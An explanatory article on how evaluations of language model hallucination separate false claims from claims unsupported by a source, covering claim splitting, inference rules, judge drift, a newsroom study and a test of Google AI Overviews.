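# Evaluating factuality and unsupported inference in language model answers: test design and metrics

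## False claims, unsupported claims and the parts of a retest

Factuality evaluation measures how often the statements in a language model's answers are true. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A related kind of test measures whether a particular text, such as a document the user supplied or a web page the model cited, supports the statements. Researchers call this property support, groundedness or faithfulness. People call both kinds of failure "hallucination", and both kinds of test produce a percentage of bad statements. When a company adds web search to its chatbot and reports 40% fewer hallucinations, it could therefore mean fewer false statements or fewer statements without a source. A system can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

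### Six claims about a bridge

An invented case shows how the two come apart. A model receives this notice from a local newspaper:

> Wenlow Bridge reopened to traffic on 3 March after eleven months of repairs. The work cost the county £4.2 million. The bridge dates from 1931 and carries about 9,000 vehicles a day. Lorries over 18 tonnes must still take the Northgate bypass.

Someone asks what a driver should know about the bridge, and the model answers:

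> Wenlow Bridge reopened on 3 March after eleven months of repairs. The bridge, which dates from 1931, crosses the River Senn. The work cost £2.4 million, and the county ordered it because a lorry had damaged the bridge.

Suppose the notice contains one misprint, the bridge's date, which should be 1913, and is otherwise right. Suppose too that the bridge does cross the River Senn, and that the county ordered the work after a routine inspection found rust. The answer contains six claims, where a claim is one statement that someone can check on its own.

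| Claim | Against the notice | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge reopened on 3 March. | Supported | True |
| 2. The repairs took eleven months. | Supported | True |
| 3. The bridge dates from 1931. | Supported | False |
| 4. The bridge crosses the River Senn. | Not established | True |
| 5. The work cost £2.4 million. | Contradicted | False |
| 6. The county ordered the work because a lorry had damaged the bridge. | Not established | False |

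A false claim does not match the facts, whatever the source contains. An unsupported claim is one that the source does not establish, whether it is true or false. A claim can therefore be true or false and either supported or unsupported, and this short answer contains all four combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the notice | Claims 1 and 2 | Claim 3 |
| Unsupported by the notice | Claim 4 | Claims 5 and 6 |

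Half the claims are false, and the other half are unsupported. Checking them against the notice flags the river but misses the false 1931 date, because the notice supports it. Checking them against the world flags the date but passes the river, because that claim is true.

Ordinary questions can produce answers that are faithful to a passage but false, or true but unsupported by it. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who holds an office today and is given a passage naming the previous holder. If the model copies that name, its answer is faithful to the passage but out of date. If it gives a newer name, the answer may be correct, but the passage does not support it. Huang also points out that when a passage contains a wrong date, a method that makes the model rely more on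 the passage can increase both faithfulness and factual error on the same example.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished unsupported claims from false ones in machine-written summaries, and it includes an example of a claim that was unsupported but true. Trained annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article in the collection covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly put it in 2016. Such additions were rarely correct. The annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the material that the models had brought in from outside the article was wrong.

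With those models, a test of support was also a rough test of truth, but it has become a much less reliable one. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three small open models to questions that came with short reference answers. A human annotator failed an answer only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. The researchers then had other language models grade the same answers under differently worded instructions. When GPT-5.4 graded 300 answers by Mistral-7B, it failed 99% of them if told to look for support in the reference and 59% if told to look for factual errors. The human failed 51%. Anyone who used the support instruction before a change to the system and the factual one after it would have recorded a 40-point drop in the failure rate even if the change had done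 nothing. The effect varies a good deal by grader. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 54% of the same 300 answers under the support instruction and 52% under the factual one.

Two decisions made before this labelling can each shift the result. The first is how to divide the answer into claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tests models on data about city neighbourhoods and defines a claim as the smallest span that makes an independently checkable assertion. By that rule, a sentence calling an area dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit, contains three claims, and each can have a different outcome. The benchmark labels every claim for its origin (the supplied data or the model's own knowledge) and its correctness, which comes close to the four boxes above. But where the data and the world conflict, Perez treats the data as correct, so the scheme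 has no category for a claim like the 1931 date.

The other decision is how much inference to allow. The notice doesn't mention April, but eleven months of repairs that ended at the start of March must have begun around the start of April. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates sentences that a document supports explicitly from those it supports by implication, and counts both as supported. Inferences are harder to judge when the reader must supply a fact that isn't in the document, and careful people can disagree about them.

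### Contradicted and not established

Claims 5 and 6 are both false and unsupported, but only claim 5 contradicts the notice. Its figure of £2.4 million conflicts with the printed figure. Claim 6 is an unsupported inference because the model supplied a cause, and nothing in the notice concerns the lorry. A contradicted claim, one that conflicts with the source, is false if the source is right. A claim that the source neither establishes nor contradicts may be true or false.

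The distinction between false and unsupported claims predates chatbots. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and its standard labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs by showing workers a photograph's caption but not the photograph. The workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). If the original caption described two dogs running through a field, it would be definitely true that there are animals outdoors, possibly true that the dogs are puppies chasing a stick, and definitely false that they are sitting on a couch.

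Other workers then labelled a tenth of the pairs again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The low agreement on neutral matters for a test of support because many unsupported claims fall under that label. Contradiction can also be hard to judge when it is unclear whether two sentences refer to the same thing. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" conflict only if both are about the same boat.

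*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking dataset, applied the three-way scheme to claims checked against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote and altered 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia sentences, then labeled each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The researchers set a strict standard for Refuted. If the claim was that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, they wanted the label NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships. They told annotators not to use their own knowledge of the world when choosing a label.

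Some later work uses fewer labels, and some uses more. *TRUE* (2022), which applies one protocol to several datasets, combines refuted and neutral claims into a single "inconsistent" class. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents that store past conversations, uses four labels: supported, unsupported, contradicted and unverifiable. Readers need to know which labels were used for each published rate before comparing two of them. For example, the bridge answer has one bad claim in six if only contradictions count, but three in six if unsupported claims count too.

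Valjakka and colleagues write S ⊨ c when source S gives enough evidence for claim c, and S ⊨ ¬c when S contradicts c. A claim c is unsupported whenever S ⊨ c fails. As long as the source does not contradict itself, every contradicted claim is also unsupported, but many unsupported claims are not contradicted. Even a contradicted claim can be true. If the model had written that the bridge dates from 1913, the claim would have been correct even though it contradicted the notice.

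### The world, or what the model had access to

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test) for hallucination, draw the line in a slightly different place. They judge factuality against the world, using established reference sources. They judge hallucination against what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the input it received for the task. An answer that conflicts with the input, or lacks support there, is an intrinsic hallucination. An answer inconsistent with the training data is an extrinsic one. (Maynez and colleagues had used "extrinsic" for anything a summary adds from outside its document, so the same word now has two meanings in the literature.)

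On this view, a false answer need not be a hallucination. A model trained only on text from before the summer of 2024, asked about the latest Summer Olympics, would name Tokyo. That answer was wrong by the end of the year, but it agreed with everything the model had been able to learn. The 1931 date is likewise false but consistent with the input. The River Senn is harder to classify. It goes beyond the notice, so it is an intrinsic hallucination if the task was to report the notice, but the name may well have been in the training data.

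Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model, can add knowledge. The scheme's weak point is that outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. HalluLens therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and its short-answer task grades each answer against one drawn from a Wikipedia page. In practice, this task is very close to a factuality test with carefully chosen questions.

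Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, reply that no single dividing line works for every test. They argue that every test assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world that the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. For example, a model might be given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answer that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination, but one who works on general questions would not. Liu and colleagues ask what "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures if nobody has stated the reference, which seems the right question. However, their own definition counts only claims that are false under the chosen reference and excludes "unknown" ones. A test of whether answers stick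 to their sources would therefore miss much of the unsupported material if it used this definition.

When an evaluation checks claims against cited pages, the page it uses can change from one sentence to the next. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) checks each claim against the page the system chose to cite, so a system can score well on support while citing the wrong pages.

### Four basic measures

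Suppose the tester asks the same model four more questions about the notice. Three of the replies contain a total of six claims, one of which is unsupported. When asked the remaining question, who designed the bridge, the model replies that it does not know, which is an abstention. Across all five questions, the model has now given four answers containing twelve claims, four of which are unsupported.

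| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-claim rate | unsupported claims ÷ all checked claims | 4 ÷ 12 = 33% |
| Answer failure rate | answers with at least one unsupported claim ÷ answers given | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Coverage | needed facts correctly stated ÷ all needed facts | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% (first answer only) |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |

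To measure coverage, the tester needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Here the list included the reopening date, the length of the repairs, their cost, the weight limit and the route for heavy lorries. The first answer gave the date and the length correctly, got the cost wrong and left out the rest.

An answer fails if it contains a single bad claim, so longer answers fail more often. If each claim independently has probability p of being unsupported, an answer with n claims fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, an answer with five claims fails 23% of the time and an answer with twenty claims fails 64% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula is only a guide, but shortening answers can lower the failure rate without making any claim more reliable. A true statement can also cause an answer to fail. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination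 Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) fail a response if the supplied text does not support one span, even if that span is correct.

The unsupported-claim rate has the opposite weakness, because a model can keep it low by saying very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured this on Formula 1 race data, where a program can list every fact that a good explanation of a pit stop should include. Precision is the share of claims that the data support, or one minus the unsupported-claim rate. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models, 0.89, but covered 0.46 of the relevant facts. It came last on the harmonic mean of precision (P) and coverage (R), 2PR ÷ (P + R), with 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lower precision, 0.82, but came first with 0.83 because it covered 0.84 of the facts. Average coverage among five of the models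 fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when they were told to state everything they could support.

Abstention can also make error rates misleading. On the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the time and got 48% of its attempted answers wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, declined 14% of the time and got 85% wrong. Llama's error rate is much lower, but it answered only 9% of all the questions correctly, compared with 13% for Qwen. Every error rate therefore needs a stated denominator. In the bridge example, the table gives an error rate of 50%, but dividing failed answers by all five questions would give 40%.

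### The parts of a retest

Now suppose the operator adds a grounding fix (any change meant to tie answers to sources), in this case an instruction to use only the notice. Asked the first question again, the model replies that the bridge reopened on 3 March after eleven months of repairs costing £4.2 million, and that it dates from 1931. The unsupported-claim rate for that question drops from 50% to zero, and coverage rises from 40% to 60%. The false date remains because it is in the notice, so no instruction to follow the notice could have removed it.

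A retest means running a test again after a change and comparing the new results with the earlier ones. It has six parts, and an unnoticed change in any of them can spoil the result.

1. The prompt set is the fixed collection of questions or tasks; if someone replaces or rewords some of them, part of the difference comes from the new wording.
2. The old system supplies the "before" results; if its provider has updated the model behind the same name, those results describe a system that no longer exists.
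3. One change separates the old system from the new; if a newer model arrives together with web search, nobody can tell which of them moved the score.
4. The new answers come from running the changed system on the same prompts; if the length limit or the number of attempts differs, the test has measured the settings as well.
5. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a claim is correct or supported; if the judge changes, the score can move while every answer stays the same.
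6. The comparison sets the two results side by side; if one of them leaves out abstentions and the other does not, the percentages have different denominators.

The last fault appears in published work, sometimes with a warning. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, reports correctness and faithfulness separately. It cautions against comparing its faithfulness figures across all configurations because the number and type of responses used to calculate them vary.

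*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can raise or lower benchmark scores. The size of the effect is less certain, because language models both graded the answers and checked that the meaning was unchanged, and no human study validated their judgments.

Judge models make errors, and replacing one with another can also change the scores. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judge models on four datasets. They found that upgrades were not interchangeable and that only one, between two small Qwen models, brought a robust gain. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had different versions of a judge rate the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals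 the same score. These were ratings of quality, so the figures may not carry over to judgments of support, but they show that a newer judge is not always stricter.

A fairly cheap safeguard against unnoticed changes in the judge is to set aside a fixed group of items with human labels and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals (Li 2026, *Who Drifted*). Changes to the product cannot affect those items, so if their scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed. In 60 runs with a real, unannounced change of judge version, Li's method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product.

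## Unsupported inference in answers drawn from documents: a newsroom test

Journalists often have more documents than they can read, and some now put their questions to a chatbot with access to the documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested whether three such tools make only claims that the documents support. Most of the errors they found were unsupported inferences, like the claim about the lorry in the bridge example, and few were wrong names or numbers.

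### The test

The researchers collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then wrote five prompts, ranging from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow request for those arguments point by point as they appear in one Supreme Court case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, with testimonies, data and page numbers. Another prompt was a request to compare that case with a Washington Post article about it.

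The researchers ran each prompt with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. They drew the smaller sets at random but always included the two documents named in the comparison prompt. They ran the test in July and August 2025 on ChatGPT (with GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them in its answers. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents per project, so the researchers could not test it on the full set. The test produced 15 answers each from Gemini and NotebookLM and 10 from ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the kinds of error matter more than the rates.

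One of the researchers read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and coded each error by type and severity. Nobody else coded them, so the study has no measure of agreement between coders. Twelve answers contained at least one error, an answer failure rate of 30%.

| Tool | Answers with an error | Errors per failed answer | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 | 0.4 |
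| ChatGPT | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 | 1.6 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. ChatGPT and Gemini have the same failure rate, but Gemini made well over twice as many errors per answer. On that measure, ChatGPT is much closer to NotebookLM.

The paper is inconsistent about which tool had 10 answers. Its methods section lists ChatGPT, as in the table, but its results section gives Gemini 4 failures in 10 answers and ChatGPT 6 in 15. The methods section is almost certainly right, because only the table's counts match the paper's error percentages. The paper rates five errors as "alarming", its highest grade of severity, and puts them at 14% of the total. The table's counts give 6 + 6 + 24 = 36 errors, and 5 out of 36 is 14%. Swapping the counts gives 31 errors, which would make the share 16%. The discrepancy matters little here, because both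 tools have a failure rate of 40% either way.

The paper also uses the wrong denominator when it reports that 64% of the failed answers introduced inaccuracies or tangents. No whole number of answers out of 12 comes to 64%. The figure is the share of errors, 23 of 36, that the annotator graded moderate or alarming.

### What the models added

The models commonly invented descriptions of documents. They described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners" with no basis in the text. Such claims are often true, since lawyers are the usual readers of a court filing, but they are still unsupported.

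In the other pattern, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, the model presents someone's opinion as fact. It turned a senator's view at a hearing into an uncontested fact about the dangers of TikTok, and it asserted as its own the worries of a source quoted in a news article. Sometimes it hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way. In the notation of the previous section, the document S establishes that the senator said c, but it doesn't follow that S ⊨ c. The missing name is a serious loss for a reporter, who can't judge whether to believe a speaker without knowing who it is.

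The models also added motives that were not in their sources. In one of the errors graded alarming, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

The paper concludes that the models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", which goes a little too far because the annotator also found a wrongly expanded acronym and several fabricated quotations. Fabricated quotations are invented facts, and they are among the most serious errors a newspaper can make. Still, nearly all the errors fell under "miscellaneous" in the taxonomy the researchers borrowed, which has categories for errors such as wrong numbers and wrong times. They suggest adding two categories, one for unsupported descriptions of a source or its audience and one for lost attribution. They give no count for either, so it is unclear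 from the study which is more common.

### How far 40 answers can go

Hagar and colleagues infer that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, and they attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations. The sample is too small to support either conclusion.

Put ChatGPT and Gemini together and the comparison is 10 failures in 25 answers against 2 in 15. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this unusual would arise if the tools were equally reliable. Imagine dealing the 12 failures at random among the 40 answers, 15 of which belong to NotebookLM. On average NotebookLM would receive 4.5 of them. The probability that it receives exactly k is

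C(15, k) × C(25, 12 − k) ÷ C(40, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the results for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives 7.4%. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely outcomes at the other end, where NotebookLM receives seven or more, and these add 7.8%. The p-value is therefore about 0.15, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. The same percentages on twice as many answers would have passed it.

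The 95% confidence intervals overlap. NotebookLM failed on 2 of 15 answers, which gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for its failure rate. The interval for the other two tools combined is 21% to 61%. If the single annotator had failed one more NotebookLM answer, its failure rate would have been 20%, and the gap between the tools would have been twofold instead of threefold.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the 40 answers as independent when they come from only five prompts. ChatGPT and Gemini both failed the comparison prompt at every document count, accounting for five of their ten failures. Without that prompt, their combined failure rate falls from 40% to 25%. Asking how a court case and a newspaper article resemble each other may also lead a model to comment on what kind of document each one is.

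The researchers call their results directional and acknowledge that, because they tested whole systems, they cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how it handles documents. ChatGPT also used retrieval, which makes it even harder to credit NotebookLM's design for its fewer errors. The study is stronger evidence that all three tools make these errors in ordinary use than that one tool makes fewer of them.

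### Circumstantial inference in dialogue summaries

A year earlier, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had described a similar pattern in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, a study of how GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarized everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he must work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is the natural guess, though nobody in the conversation says so.

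The paper calls this circumstantial inference, meaning a claim based on indirect clues, with no direct evidence in the text. It explains this using the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers don't tell each other what both already know. Parents don't remind each other whose child they are discussing, so a model summarizing their conversation for outsiders has to either leave the relationship out or guess, and the guess can be wrong. In another example, a model inferred that Peyton was Cameron's daughter because Cameron called her "Honey", but she could just as well have been Cameron's wife.

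Two linguists marked the unsupported or distorted passages, and one of the researchers, also a linguist, sorted them by type. About 38% of the two language models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained for summarizing. GPT-4 made fewer errors overall than the older systems, so the higher share of circumstantial inferences partly reflects a drop in cruder mistakes. More than half of the older models' errors were logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for the language models.

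The mix of errors about who did or said what had also changed. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors were confusions over what a pronoun or noun referred to. In the language models' summaries, 58% of them credited a statement or fact to the wrong person, an error closely related to the lost attribution in the newsroom test.

Ferracane and colleagues do not think every circumstantial inference should count as an error. They argue that a guess about family ties may be reasonable and even useful in casual conversation, but that inferring a patient has diabetes from talk of blood sugar is different. This view is sensible, but it means the tester has to decide which inferences to count as errors in each field, and the score depends on that decision.

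### Where permitted inference ends

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* shows how much text that decision can affect. Its two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models and found that the document supported 61% explicitly and another 13% by implication. For example, one summary said that a 2021 athletics championship was not the first to skip the bidding process. The article implied this by saying that the 2007 event had also skipped it.

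A further 9% of the sentences needed outside knowledge to confirm. One article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call that a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't know that the winner receives a green jacket could not confirm it from the article. The remaining sentences were mostly contradicted or fabricated, about 15% of the total.

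With separate labels, a tester can calculate the failure rate under more than one rule without regrading. Counting only contradicted and fabricated sentences gives 15%. Adding those that need outside knowledge gives 24%, and also adding the implied ones gives 37%. The choice of rule is especially important for GPT-5. Of its sentences, 6% were contradicted or fabricated, but another 16% were in the uncertain group, mostly because they needed outside knowledge. HallOumi++, an automatic support checker, also has a separate label for inferred claims.

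Most tests instead give the judge a single rule and a yes-or-no question, and the rules differ widely. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the more lenient rules. Its program writes pairs of conversations about a reference document, plants a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and tests whether judge models can find it. Before a pair enters the benchmark, another model checks that every other claim has support. Its instructions count reasonable inferences and combinations of several statements as grounded, but not "unsupported extrapolation". A strict judge could therefore object to an inference that this check allowed, and lose marks for finding a real weakness other than the planted flaw. *FaithLens* (2025) also gives the judge models it compares a lenient rule, under which the document need not state a claim but should strongly imply it.

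The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is much stricter. A sentence passes only if the document directly supports or trivially entails it. Unsupported inference is listed as a reason to fail a sentence, and the judge must fail anything doubtful. Irany and Akwafuo (2026) use an even stricter standard in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their test of a system that answers questions about biomedical papers, a claim passes only if the evidence directly justifies its full meaning. Incomplete, vague or indirect evidence counts as no support.

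A judge model given strict instructions may still be too lenient. Irany and Akwafuo put 25 questions to their system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write answers from five papers. The judge model, Amazon Nova Pro, passed all 200 claims it examined. The claims may all have been supported, since the answering model was also told to avoid unsupported inference and to make one factual claim per sentence. But no person checked the judge's decisions, and a judge that approved everything would have produced the same score. Planting a few unsupported claims among the 200, much as Tang and colleagues plant flaws in their conversations, would have helped show whether the judge could detect them. Even with a perfect judge and independent claims, zero failures in 200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

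### Vectara's leaderboard

A tester can also instruct the model under test not to infer. Vectara, which sells tools for building and checking retrieval systems, publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries stray from the source. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Each model is instructed to use only the given passage and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length, and the instructions include the sentence "Do not infer."

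A separate program called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, so it is a kind of answer failure rate. Vectara describes no matching rule on inference for HHEM. A summary that breaks the instruction with a sound inference could therefore pass or fail, depending on how HHEM scores such cases.

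In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe Vectara's original leaderboard and, because of limits they saw in existing detectors, propose another kind of judge, FaithJudge. It is a language model that consults a pool of hallucinations marked by human annotators. How such a judge separates sound inference from error depends on the annotators' examples as well as any written rule.

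The leaderboard also reports an answer rate, the percentage of articles that a model properly summarized. Vectara leaves out of the hallucination rate any article that a model says it is unable to summarize. If a model would hallucinate on 10 articles in 100 but refuses five of those ten, its hallucination rate drops from 10% to 5 in 95, or 5.3%, although its summaries are no better. Vectara's chart of the top 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this effect but would still admit the model in this example.

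When the new version came out, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest, had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. Rates were generally much higher than on the old leaderboard. Vectara attributes this to longer and harder articles, which is plausible, since its results show more failures on both. But the prompt also changed. The old one told models to stick to the passage and did not mention inference, so a model's scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

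### One answer under different rules

A second invented report about Wenlow Bridge shows what the choice of rule does to a score.

> The county council heard evidence on Wenlow Bridge on 12 May. Councillor Mara Holt said that the 18-tonne limit was strangling local firms. Two haulage companies told the hearing that they had left the town since the limit began in 2022. A report by the county engineer put the cost of strengthening the bridge at £9 million. The council's roads budget for the year is £6 million. Councillors will vote on the work in June.

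Asked for a summary, a model replies:

> Councillors will vote in June on strengthening the bridge. The work would cost more than the council's roads budget for the year. Two haulage companies have left the town because of the weight limit, which is strangling local firms. The engineer's report is written for specialists.

The first column of grades below follows the rule in *RankJudge*. The second follows *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, which lets a summary state a quotation as fact if the document makes clear who said it. The third follows *Averaging Bias*, and the last follows Irany and Akwafuo.

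| Claim | Reasonable inference passes | Clearly sourced quotation passes as fact | Only trivial inference passes | Only direct evidence passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vote is in June. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. The work would cost more than the roads budget. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3. Two companies left because of the limit. | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4. The limit is strangling local firms. | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
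| 5. The engineer's report addresses specialists. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Unsupported-claim rate | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Some of these grades are debatable. Claim 2 fails in the last column on a literal reading because no sentence in the report compares the two sums, but many judges would pass it. Claim 3 is a circumstantial inference. The companies said only that they had left since the limit began, but they said it at a hearing about the bridge, so the cause is a reasonable guess. Counting this claim as extrapolation would raise the first rate to 60%. Vectara's instruction not to infer, taken literally, gives the same grades as the last column.

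Changing the rule doubles the unsupported-claim rate from 40% to 80% for the same answer. The first two rules both give a rate of 40% but mark different claims as unsupported, so equal rates do not show that two tests detected the same problem.

The rule also determines whether a test can detect an improvement. Suppose the operator tells the model to name the speaker whenever it reports an opinion, and claim 4 becomes "Councillor Holt said that the limit was strangling local firms", which the document directly supports. The rate falls from 40% to 20% under the first rule, from 60% to 40% under the third and from 80% to 60% under the last. It stays at 40% under the second rule, because the claim had already passed without the councillor's name. A newsroom that used the second rule for its retest would conclude that the instruction had no effect, even though it had corrected the attribution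 drift.

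## Google AI Overviews: more correct answers, fewer supported ones

A test of Google's AI Overviews compared the product before and after a change of model, whereas the newsroom test compared several tools at one point in time. More of the answers were correct after the change, but fewer were fully supported by the pages they cited.

AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that Google has placed above its search results since 2024, with links to web pages as sources. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to measure how accurate they are. Oumi put the same questions to Google in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model answered the most complex ones, and in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The Times published the results that April, and The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026).

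### How the test worked

The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024 and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as which American TV station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. To make the set hard, the annotators also had to discard any question that OpenAI models answered correctly in all four responses.

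For each question, Oumi's pipeline went through four steps.

1. An automated browser searched Google for the question, expanded the overview and took a screenshot. If no overview appeared, the browser waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.
2. A text-recognition model converted the screenshot to text, and the browser downloaded the cited pages. Most links pointed to a text fragment, meaning a particular passage on the page, and the pipeline extracted that passage.
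3. GPT-5 judged whether the overview gave the correct answer, using SimpleQA's reference answer.
4. HallOumi++, Oumi's own support checker, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

An overview counted as fully supported only if every claim passed the last step, so the share that was not fully supported is an answer failure rate.

HallOumi++ is an unreleased successor to HallOumi, a small model that Oumi (2025) trained to treat every statement in an answer as a claim and to check it without making assumptions. HallOumi++ replaces the labels "supported" and "unsupported" with a longer list that includes "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". Oumi does not explain which of these labels counted as support in the test, and that decision alone can change a rate considerably, as the second bridge report showed.

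### Accuracy and the joint rate

Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. Among the correct overviews, however, the share with at least one claim that the links did not support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the share of overviews that were correct by the share of correct ones with full support gives a joint rate for all overviews:

P(correct and supported) = P(correct) × P(supported | correct)

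The share of overviews that are both correct and fully supported is about 54% for Gemini 2 (0.85 × 0.63) and about 40% for Gemini 3 (0.91 × 0.44). The second factor must be the support rate among correct overviews. The rate for all overviews would give the right result only if correct and incorrect ones were fully supported equally often.

| Out of 100 overviews | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
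|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 31 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 9 |

The upgrade cut wrong answers by 40%, from 15 in 100 to 9, but the joint rate worsened by about a quarter. Which measure matters more depends on the reader. People who read only the overview were better off with Gemini 3, at least for questions like these, but people who follow the links to check it were more likely to find a claim that the links did not support.

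Oumi reports the joint rate for Gemini 3 as 39%, a difference small enough to come from rounding, and calls these correct, fully supported overviews "trustworthy". By that definition 61% were untrustworthy, but the figure in the title of Oumi's post is 50%. The title seems to refer to overviews with unsupported claims, which were between 51% and 60% of the total according to the table, depending on how many of the incorrect overviews were fully supported.

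The wrong answers included different kinds of errors. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but it opened in 1986. According to The Star, one of the three linked pages gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's own list, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. Better sources might have prevented the first error, but Google made the second even though it had linked to the right page.

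### One question, many claims

GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked every claim in the overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the correct age at which Dick Drago, a baseball pitcher, had died but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview counts as correct under GPT-5's check. The first answer about Wenlow Bridge would also count as correct if someone had asked only when the bridge reopened, even though the answer gave the wrong cost and invented a lorry.

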